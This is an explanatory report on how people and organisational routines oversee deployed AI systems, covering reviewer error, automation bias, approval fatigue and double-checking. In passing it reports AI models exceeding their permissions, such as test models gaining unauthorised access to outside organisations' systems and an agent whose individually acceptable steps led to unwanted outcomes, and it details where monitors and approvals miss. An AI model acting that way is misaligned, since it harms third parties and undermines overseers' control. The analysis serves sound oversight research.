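# Individual reviewers and organisational routines in the oversight of deployed AI systems

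## What does overseeing a deployed AI system involve?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to notice when an AI system is causing harm, or is about to, and to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a company can employ many reviewers and still lack effective oversight.

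Companies oversee deployed AI systems in two ways. They assign named people to review outputs, flags and requests, and they set procedures for who hears about a problem, who decides what to do, and when a system stops. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that requirement does not establish which method catches and stops harm.

### Public products and internal agents

A deployed AI system is one that is doing real tasks for somebody, rather than still in development. The most familiar are public products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are chatbots, but some systems are used only by the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment. Many of these systems are agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running code and using other software, with little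 human input.

Overseeing deployed AI systems includes overseeing the agents a company uses internally. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with much more access, sometimes including the company's private code and the ability to start training new models. When a public chatbot misbehaves, complaints, screenshots and news stories follow, but nobody outside the company sees an internal agent misbehave unless the company chooses to tell them, so the company's own oversight may be the only oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will run inside the companies that develop them before they run anywhere else.

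The damage can also affect outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that, while being tested rather than deployed, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

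### A flagged conversation

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several evenings that he wants to hurt his former colleagues, and then asks how to find out which of them work late. Software that scans conversations flags the exchange, and a member of staff opens it. She is a reviewer, someone whose job is to examine and judge an AI system's outputs, actions or flagged cases. She has to work out whether the man is venting, writing a thriller or planning an attack.

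If a reviewer thinks a threat may be real, she probably cannot call the police on her own authority. She passes the case to a specialist, who may pass it to a manager who can. The route from the person who notices a concern to someone with the power to act on it is called the escalation path. It is part of an organisational routine, a repeated procedure that sets who does what, in what order and what triggers each step, regardless of who holds the post. If a colleague covers the reviewer's queue while she is on holiday, the case should follow the same path.

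OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag activity and trained staff then read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation for which the user may lose the account, or escalate it for closer review. A small subset of cases receives an in-depth investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Each company decides how much the first reviewer may do alone. OpenAI's earlier policy, *Helping people when they need it most*, described a small team with the authority to ban accounts itself.

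These are a company's descriptions of its own procedures, so they are good evidence of how the procedures are meant to work but weak evidence of how well they do. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts a real case, in which a Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her to the police over violent ideas she had described to Claude.

### Before, during or after

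In the example, the reviewer steps in after the chatbot has replied. People can also step in at other points, and when they do so affects everything that follows.

One option is to require a person's approval before each action the system proposes. Another is to let the system act by default while someone monitors it and can halt or correct it. The last is to review records afterwards of what the system did and change the system or its rules for the future. Specialists often call these "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", the terms that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses. The plain descriptions are safer because the jargon has a muddled history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where the human had a different job in each, and *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises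 a typical definition as vague to the point of being meaningless.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a distinction between approvers and monitors by the researchers Baum and Laux. An approver is a necessary part of the process that produces the output, whereas a monitor stands outside that process and can only correct it. A system that needs approval therefore waits if the person overseeing it is asleep, while a monitored system keeps running.

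*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists how each form of oversight can fail. Approval is the strongest control but also the slowest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when requests come too fast. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time. This problem is related to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants), which experimenters have studied at length. Review after the fact can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late. The paper proposes layering the three and keeping approval for the cases with the highest stakes.

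Approval is especially difficult with agents because nobody can sign off thousands of small steps. Checking each step can also miss problems with the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

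Many businesses are already giving up human approval of some changes made by AI agents. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they let certain changes to live software go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A 19-point drop in one month suggests that opinion is not settled, though the lower figure is still a majority.

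### Five steps

Whichever form a company picks, somebody or something has to get through the same sequence. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Adding learning as a separate step gives five:

1. Detect: a monitor or a person notices the dangerous conversation or action.
2. Judge: a reviewer recognises that the danger is real.
3. Decide: someone with the authority to act chooses to do so.
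4. Act: the ban, the shutdown or the call to the police happens, and happens soon enough to work.
5. Learn: the organisation changes something so that the next case goes better.

The first four form a chain, and harm gets through if any one of them fails. The chance that oversight averts a given harm is therefore a product:

P(averted) = P(detect) × P(judge correctly, given detection) × P(decide to act, given both) × P(action works, given all three)

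In a hypothetical company, the monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases, reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see, managers act on half of the cases that reviewers recognise, and half of those actions come in time. The company then averts harm in only 18% of dangerous cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18), even though the monitor and the reviewers both seem to perform respectably.

Now suppose the company has money for one improvement. Training reviewers to recognise 95% of real cases, up from 80%, would raise the total from 0.18 to 0.21. Fixing the decision step so that managers act on 90% of the cases that reach them, up from 50%, would raise it to 0.32. The total is found by multiplying the rates for each step, so an improvement multiplies it by the ratio of the new rate to the old, which is about 1.2 for the reviewers and 1.8 for the managers. With the original figures for the two later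 steps, even a perfect monitor and perfect reviewers would only bring the total to 0.25, because those steps together lose three quarters of the cases.

The model is crude. It counts only the harm that this chain averts, and leaves out harm averted because a person changes his mind or a friend talks him out of it. The four numbers also affect each other. A more sensitive monitor sends reviewers more flags, and hurried reviewers may judge worse, so a gain at the first step can be lost at the second. Each probability must therefore be conditional on the step before, which means the reviewers' score must be measured on the cases that reach them, at the pace they arrive.

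Learning, the fifth step, is left out of the product of the four factors because it comes too late to affect the current case, but it changes those factors for later cases. For example, after pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. However, the set of situations was small and the company assessed its own results.

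### Why most flags are false

The reviewer's job is harder than one would expect from the 0.8 figure, because real danger is rare. When the base rate (the share of examined cases that are real problems) is low, even a very good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous (the figures are again invented), and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 92% of the time but would prevent no harm, so a reviewer's overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of oversight.

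Catching more real cases improves this ratio only slightly. A monitor that caught 99% would flag 99 real cases among roughly 1,100 flags. Cutting false alarms to a tenth improves the ratio far more, leaving about 100 false alarms and 90 real cases, so nearly half of all flags would be correct. However, the two error rates are linked. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. For a given quality of evidence, requiring more of it before raising a flag reduces false alarms but increases the miss rate, the share of real problems that go unflagged.

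Human review is useful here. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the 90 real cases and wrongly pass on 5% of the 1,000 harmless ones, the next person up the escalation path receives 72 real cases and 50 harmless ones. This raises the share of real cases from 8% to 59%, which is high enough for a manager to work with.

Reviewers who see only flagged conversations will never see the ten dangerous ones that the monitor missed. Those ten are among almost 999,000 other unflagged conversations, so staff reading these at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. A company can easily count its false alarms, but it usually doesn't discover a miss until it leads to an incident.

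There are few real figures on how rare such cases are. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gives no breakdown. That is a tiny number for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, though it does not show how many referrals were warranted or how many threats nobody referred.

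### People inside routines

Research on organisations gives little support for a clean choice between trusting alert individuals and trusting bureaucratic procedures. *Organizational Routines*, a research site at Michigan State University, uses the standard definition of a routine by the organisation scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, which includes the people involved: "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues distinguish a routine's abstract pattern from the specific things that specific people do at specific times. They hold that a routine needs both, because nobody could recognise or repeat the activity without the pattern, and "nothing ever happens" unless people act.

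They also warn against confusing a routine with the document that describes it. One of their examples is a study of filing in triplicate, a procedure with seven clearly defined steps. In practice the steps quickly got complicated, and the people involved used their own practical sense to make it look in the end as if they had followed the sequence. Someone auditing an oversight process from its records could likewise find a complete log even though the reviewers had improvised a good deal, sometimes sensibly and sometimes not.

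A reviewer also depends on arrangements made by other people, which determine which flags reach her, how many minutes she has for each, how much of the conversation she may read and whom she can tell. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that one person or a whole team may do the overseeing, and Gaube and colleagues treat the overseer as a role that different people can fill. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk of diffused responsibility, where each might leave a problem to the other. This could happen even if both were conscientious, so replacing either of them would not remove the risk.

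So it is more useful to ask which step fails and who or what can fix it. If reviewers misread threats, training, more context or more time per case may help. If they read the threats correctly but the cases then sit in a manager's inbox over a weekend, a deadline or a named deputy might help where better reviewers would not.

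## How reliably does one reviewer catch an AI system's errors?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous cases they see. In experiments, the figure ranges from below 15% to above 90%. Reviewers do well when errors are common and when they form their own view before seeing the system's. They do badly when, as in much oversight work, errors are rare, the system has usually been right, and they have just clicked through dozens of harmless cases.

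### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the experimenters had simulated it. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct so that the readers would trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

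| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong.

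These percentages should not be read as error rates for a real clinic. The product was imaginary, and its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, a high rate for a tool that a hospital would keep using. Such frequent errors could raise or lower a reader's own error rate, because they give her more wrong suggestions to follow but also more chances to become suspicious than she would get from a system that is nearly always right.

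Later work also finds that reviewers follow incorrect AI output, though not all of them do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is better evidence that experience matters than that experts are unaffected. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

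All of these systems mark an image or suggest a category. A chatbot or an agent can also argue for its answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the worry that this makes automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

### Fair and unfair recommendations

Following some bad advice would matter less if reviewers followed good advice much more often. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) reports a large study of lending and hiring decisions that tested this. The study was run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The 1,411 participants were banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, according to a conference paper on the study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Some received recommendations from an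 AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's recommendations as the fair system's.

A reviewer who follows fair and unfair advice at the same rate isn't screening out the unfair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias, so the improvement came from changing the system rather than from human oversight.

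In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. The Commission's summaries make this sound like two different results. EU Policy Lab (2024) says overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both descriptions can fit the 55% figure, because a recruiter who ignored the AI completely would still agree with it some of the time. The figure therefore means little without knowing how often recruiters would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice. The lack of any difference between the fair and unfair systems is a more useful finding.

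Discrimination may also be an unusually hard error for one person to catch. A recruiter can learn very little from a single rejected applicant about whether a system favours men. The bias shows up only across many decisions, which someone has to collect and examine together.

### The person and the AI together

If reviewers miss so much, adding one may not improve on the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

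On average, combinations of people and AI did better on the measured outcomes than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23).

The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

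| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesise that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no sound basis for overruling an AI that can.

That evidence is now old, because most of the AI in those experiments predates chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, with hardly any overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.35). The second figure rests on much less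 evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The findings closely match those the team reached by hand, which is reassuring.

These averages measure accuracy, speed or quality across a whole task, and most mistakes in such tasks are equally minor. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a system ten times but prevents one disaster would lower its accuracy and still be well worth employing. So the meta-analyses don't settle whether companies should have reviewers, though they do undermine the assumption that adding a person can only help.

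### Rare errors

Most of what a reviewer of a good AI system looks at is fine. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern that psychologists have studied for two decades as the low-prevalence effect.

People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when they were as rare as in screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made them common. People miss very rare targets even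 more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people demand much more evidence before reporting one, but rarity has no reliable effect on their ability to tell a target from a non-target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and measured the two separately. The effect on the evidence demanded was very large (g = -1.80, where a negative figure means that people became more reluctant to report a target). Smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, so the true effect may be smaller. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

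A little arithmetic shows why a sensible person might behave like this. Suppose that a reviewer gives each case a suspicion score. Harmless cases average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She flags everything above some threshold. If she wants to be right as often as possible, and p is the share of cases that are dangerous, her best threshold is

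threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the cases are dangerous, the reviewer's threshold is 1 and she misses 16% of the dangerous ones. When 1% are dangerous, her threshold rises to 3.3 and she misses 90% of them, but she is right about 99% of the time overall. If she kept the threshold at 1, she would be right only 84% of the time because of false alarms. Real people move their thresholds in this direction, but not this far. If the reviewer treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold in the 1% case goes back to 1.

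Nearly all of this research is about searching pictures, usually with targets in 2–5% of them. Reading a conversation or a block of code is a different task, but the same arithmetic applies. In the previous section's example, about 8% of flags were real, and a reviewer reading unflagged material would come across a real case about once in every 100,000 items.

### A better system can have a worse reviewer

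Improving an AI system makes its errors rarer, so the low-prevalence effect should lead its reviewer to miss a larger share of them. That doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because fewer errors may get through in total. At Wolfe's miss rates, if half of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses 7% of the errors, 35 get through. If 1% are wrong and she misses 30%, three get through.

More errors will get through after a switch to a more accurate AI system only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the system's error rate falls. Suppose the old system was wrong 25% of the time and reviewers missed 40% of its errors, so ten errors per 100 cases got through. If the new system is wrong 15% of the time, more errors will get through only if reviewers miss over two thirds of them (0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10), ignoring any mistakes reviewers add themselves.

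Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested almost exactly this case. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that needed mathematical ability. Without telling them, he had built the applications from an international survey that tested numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest had help from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus for accuracy.

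Recruiters with the 85% system made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% system. They spent less time on each application, put in less effort and accepted the recommendation more often. This result came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good. Experience had protected the radiologists but didn't reliably protect these recruiters, so a company can't count on seniority to solve the problem.

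Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of effort in which rarity plays no part. The reviewer checks a case only if the chance that the AI is wrong outweighs the effort of checking. In a simplified version of his model, a correct decision is worth 1 to her, the effort of checking counts as a loss of 0.2, and a check always reveals the truth. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, she checks every case, because 0.25 is more than 0.2, and makes no errors. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, she checks nothing, and 15% of her decisions are wrong. With a perfect AI, she again makes no errors. The worst results therefore come from systems that are accurate enough for the reviewer to stop checking but still make errors she would have caught.

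Under this model, reviewers would check more if checking took less effort or if mistakes had worse consequences for them. A reviewer can let errors through without being lazy or badly trained, because skipping the check is reasonable when it takes more effort than it is worth to her. The company bears most of the harm from a mistake, so it has to change these incentives.

### Approving an agent's actions

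Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. At some point, 62% of users had also stopped reviewing some requests altogether, either by switching off the prompts or by telling the tool not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer directly).

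A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to dangerous ones. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

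Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, and missed 116. The testers had stopped only six of those 116, so giving every tester a veto on top of auto mode would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, so they warrant some caution. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer protecting her company's customer database has more reason to read carefully. Auto mode may also do worse outside the test. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 overreaching actions from real use, and Anthropic conceded then that it was arguably a step backwards from careful manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions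 themselves when the stakes are high. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the testers would have done much worse than auto mode even if they had performed four times better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

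Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new users to approve all actions automatically, but also interrupt Claude more often. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. In the terms of the previous section, they change from approvers to monitors.

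This may be a better use of their attention, since they can ignore routine steps and intervene when the work starts to go wrong. But not every interruption catches an error, because people also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. Some of the shift may also not reflect a considered view about oversight, since manual approval was the default at the time and users who preferred independence had to find out how to turn it off.

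### Training, explanations, delays and feedback

Researchers have tried most of the obvious ways to help reviewers catch more errors, such as training and better software, with mixed results.

The most popular way to help reviewers is to explain the AI's reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that the field stop concentrating on them. The 2026 update found that generative AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the system explained itself. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Explanations that help people do a task also may not help them notice when a system is confidently wrong.

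*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people who learned beforehand about the drawbacks of software that marks possible tumours relied on it less and still kept its benefits. In the chest X-ray study, however, clinicians followed bad advice despite a warning. Perhaps it matters whether people are told how the tool fails or only that it does, but neither study settles this.

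Changing when reviewers see the software's output looks more promising. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that both misses and false alarms increase when detection software fails. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had participants search the mammogram themselves before the software's marks appeared. They missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When she instead let people choose whether to consult the software, few did. Someone reviewing flagged conversations could similarly read each conversation and write down a judgment before seeing the monitor's verdict. But she would have to do the whole job herself each time, which would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

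Forcing people to slow down has done little to help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried by Wolfe's group, including forced slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list more failures, including filming people as they searched and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet. A delay can help because some errors are slips by people who answer too fast, and Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which waiting did help, but people may not use the extra time to look.

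Feedback can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every case whether they had been right. The likely reason is that most feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, which reinforces the expectation that targets are rare. By contrast, people who sort borderline items into categories without feedback can widen the category as real examples become rarer, and begin to include cases they would previously have excluded. Judging whether a message is a threat seems more like sorting than like searching an image, so a reviewer who never learns the outcome of her cases might begin to flag too many.

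The effect of feedback seems to depend on what it teaches people to expect. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, experimenters exaggerated how many cancers participants were missing, and the participants began reporting too many. A company can hardly keep misleading its staff this way. It could tell them about their actual misses, but it usually doesn't know of any until something goes wrong. The remaining option is to plant known problems in the queue, but Becker and colleagues found that this helps mainly with targets that resemble the planted ones.

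### What a reviewer can add

A person is most useful when she has information that the system lacks. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This is probably because a user knows what she wanted done, even if she can't tell whether a particular command is safe. These rejections don't prove that users caught a danger, but they do show that the same people read some requests critically. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the earlier version of auto mode had allowed, it found that the checking model had usually identified the danger but had been wrong about whether the user had agreed to it, a question the user could have answered immediately.

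A company should therefore ask people fewer questions, and choose ones they can answer better than the machine. The 2026 meta-analysis supports this, since results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but only controlled experiments could show that dividing the task was the cause.

A reviewer also needs time and a manageable workload. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% over a session is hard to attribute to a lack of skill, because the commands didn't become harder to recognise. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection publication, rejects the assumption behind human oversight that operators know what to do and are able to do it. It recommends that organisations provide stable, healthy and fair working conditions.

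Feedback on past decisions helps reviewers when it shows them where the system is weak. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters were told whether they had been right after each of their first 12 decisions, and those with the weaker AI got better at working with it. The AI made errors often enough for recruiters to learn from 12 cases. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer could go months without seeing a failure.

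Finally, a reviewer who spots a problem needs the authority to override the system, or someone close by who has it. But authority won't make her notice the problem. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, yet the combination still performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Anthropic's testers also had the authority to stop all the dangerous commands, by clicking a different button.

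## Does a second reviewer or selective escalation help?

If one reviewer misses a fifth of the dangerous cases, adding a second usually helps less than one would expect, because two people looking at the same case tend to miss the same things. Carefully choosing which cases people review can do more good with the same staff, but it leaves some cases unreviewed.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

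Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of real problems, and either can escalate a case alone. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a problem doesn't make the other more likely to miss it, together they will miss only 4% of problems (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Independence is a doubtful assumption. Engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a back-up pump will fail along with the main one. One of their tools is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β (beta), comes from causes that disable all the components together. Applied to n reviewers who each miss a share q of problems, it gives:

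P(all miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If each reviewer misses 20% of problems and half of those misses have a shared cause, two reviewers will both miss 11% of problems (0.10 from shared causes plus 0.01 from independent misses that coincide). If all their misses were independent, the figure would be 4%. A third reviewer would lower the rate only to 10.1%, and no number of reviewers could lower it below 10%. Reducing the share of misses with a common cause (β) from a half to a quarter would lower the rate for two reviewers to about 7%, so a company with two reviewers may gain more by making them more independent than by hiring a third.

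The one-half is invented, and real misses don't divide neatly into shared and independent ones. But the model shows why the simple multiplication is too optimistic.

The result also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. If either can escalate a case alone, two independent reviewers who each wrongly escalate 5% of harmless cases will together escalate nearly 10%. If both must agree, they will escalate only 0.25% of harmless cases, but if each misses 20% of real cases, together they will miss 36%. A company that requires two signatures before it bans a user therefore protects more innocent users but misses more dangerous ones. These effects are smaller when the reviewers' errors have shared causes.

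### Why reviewers miss the same things

In the earlier example, a man tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his former colleagues. If the review software shows only the last few messages, neither reviewer will see what he wrote the evening before. If the monitor has labelled the conversation as probable fiction, automation bias will pull both reviewers towards the same mistake. Both may also be hurrying to clear the queue before their shift ends.

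Reviewers can also rely on each other. The first may read quickly because someone else will check the case, and the second because someone else already has. Gaube and colleagues found this diffusion of responsibility in the hiring system with two overseers.

People and software can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the software's, so the commands that got past the software were apparently harder than average for people to spot as well.

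### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly when the drug is dangerous. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and concluded that there was too little evidence to say that it reduces errors or harm. Only three studies were of good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

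An older trial in the review, which covered about 129,000 doses on geriatric wards, recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but it would have been 80% lower if the second nurse had caught 80% of the first one's errors. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors in both groups.

The likeliest explanation for such weak results is that the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses:

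| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose she has calculated and asking her colleague to confirm it. The nurses almost always followed the policy, and a record of their signatures would have shown this. But where the policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

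The results were better when nurses could choose whether to double-check. When the policy didn't require a double-check, they did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. Perhaps nurses asked for help when something looked odd, and the colleague then checked carefully. More careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

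The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about whether they work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, defended the practice similarly in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, its reply to Koyama and colleagues. The harder problem is getting staff to do independent checks at all. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later systematic review, lists the main obstacles as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. Even in a simulation of giving opioids, described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

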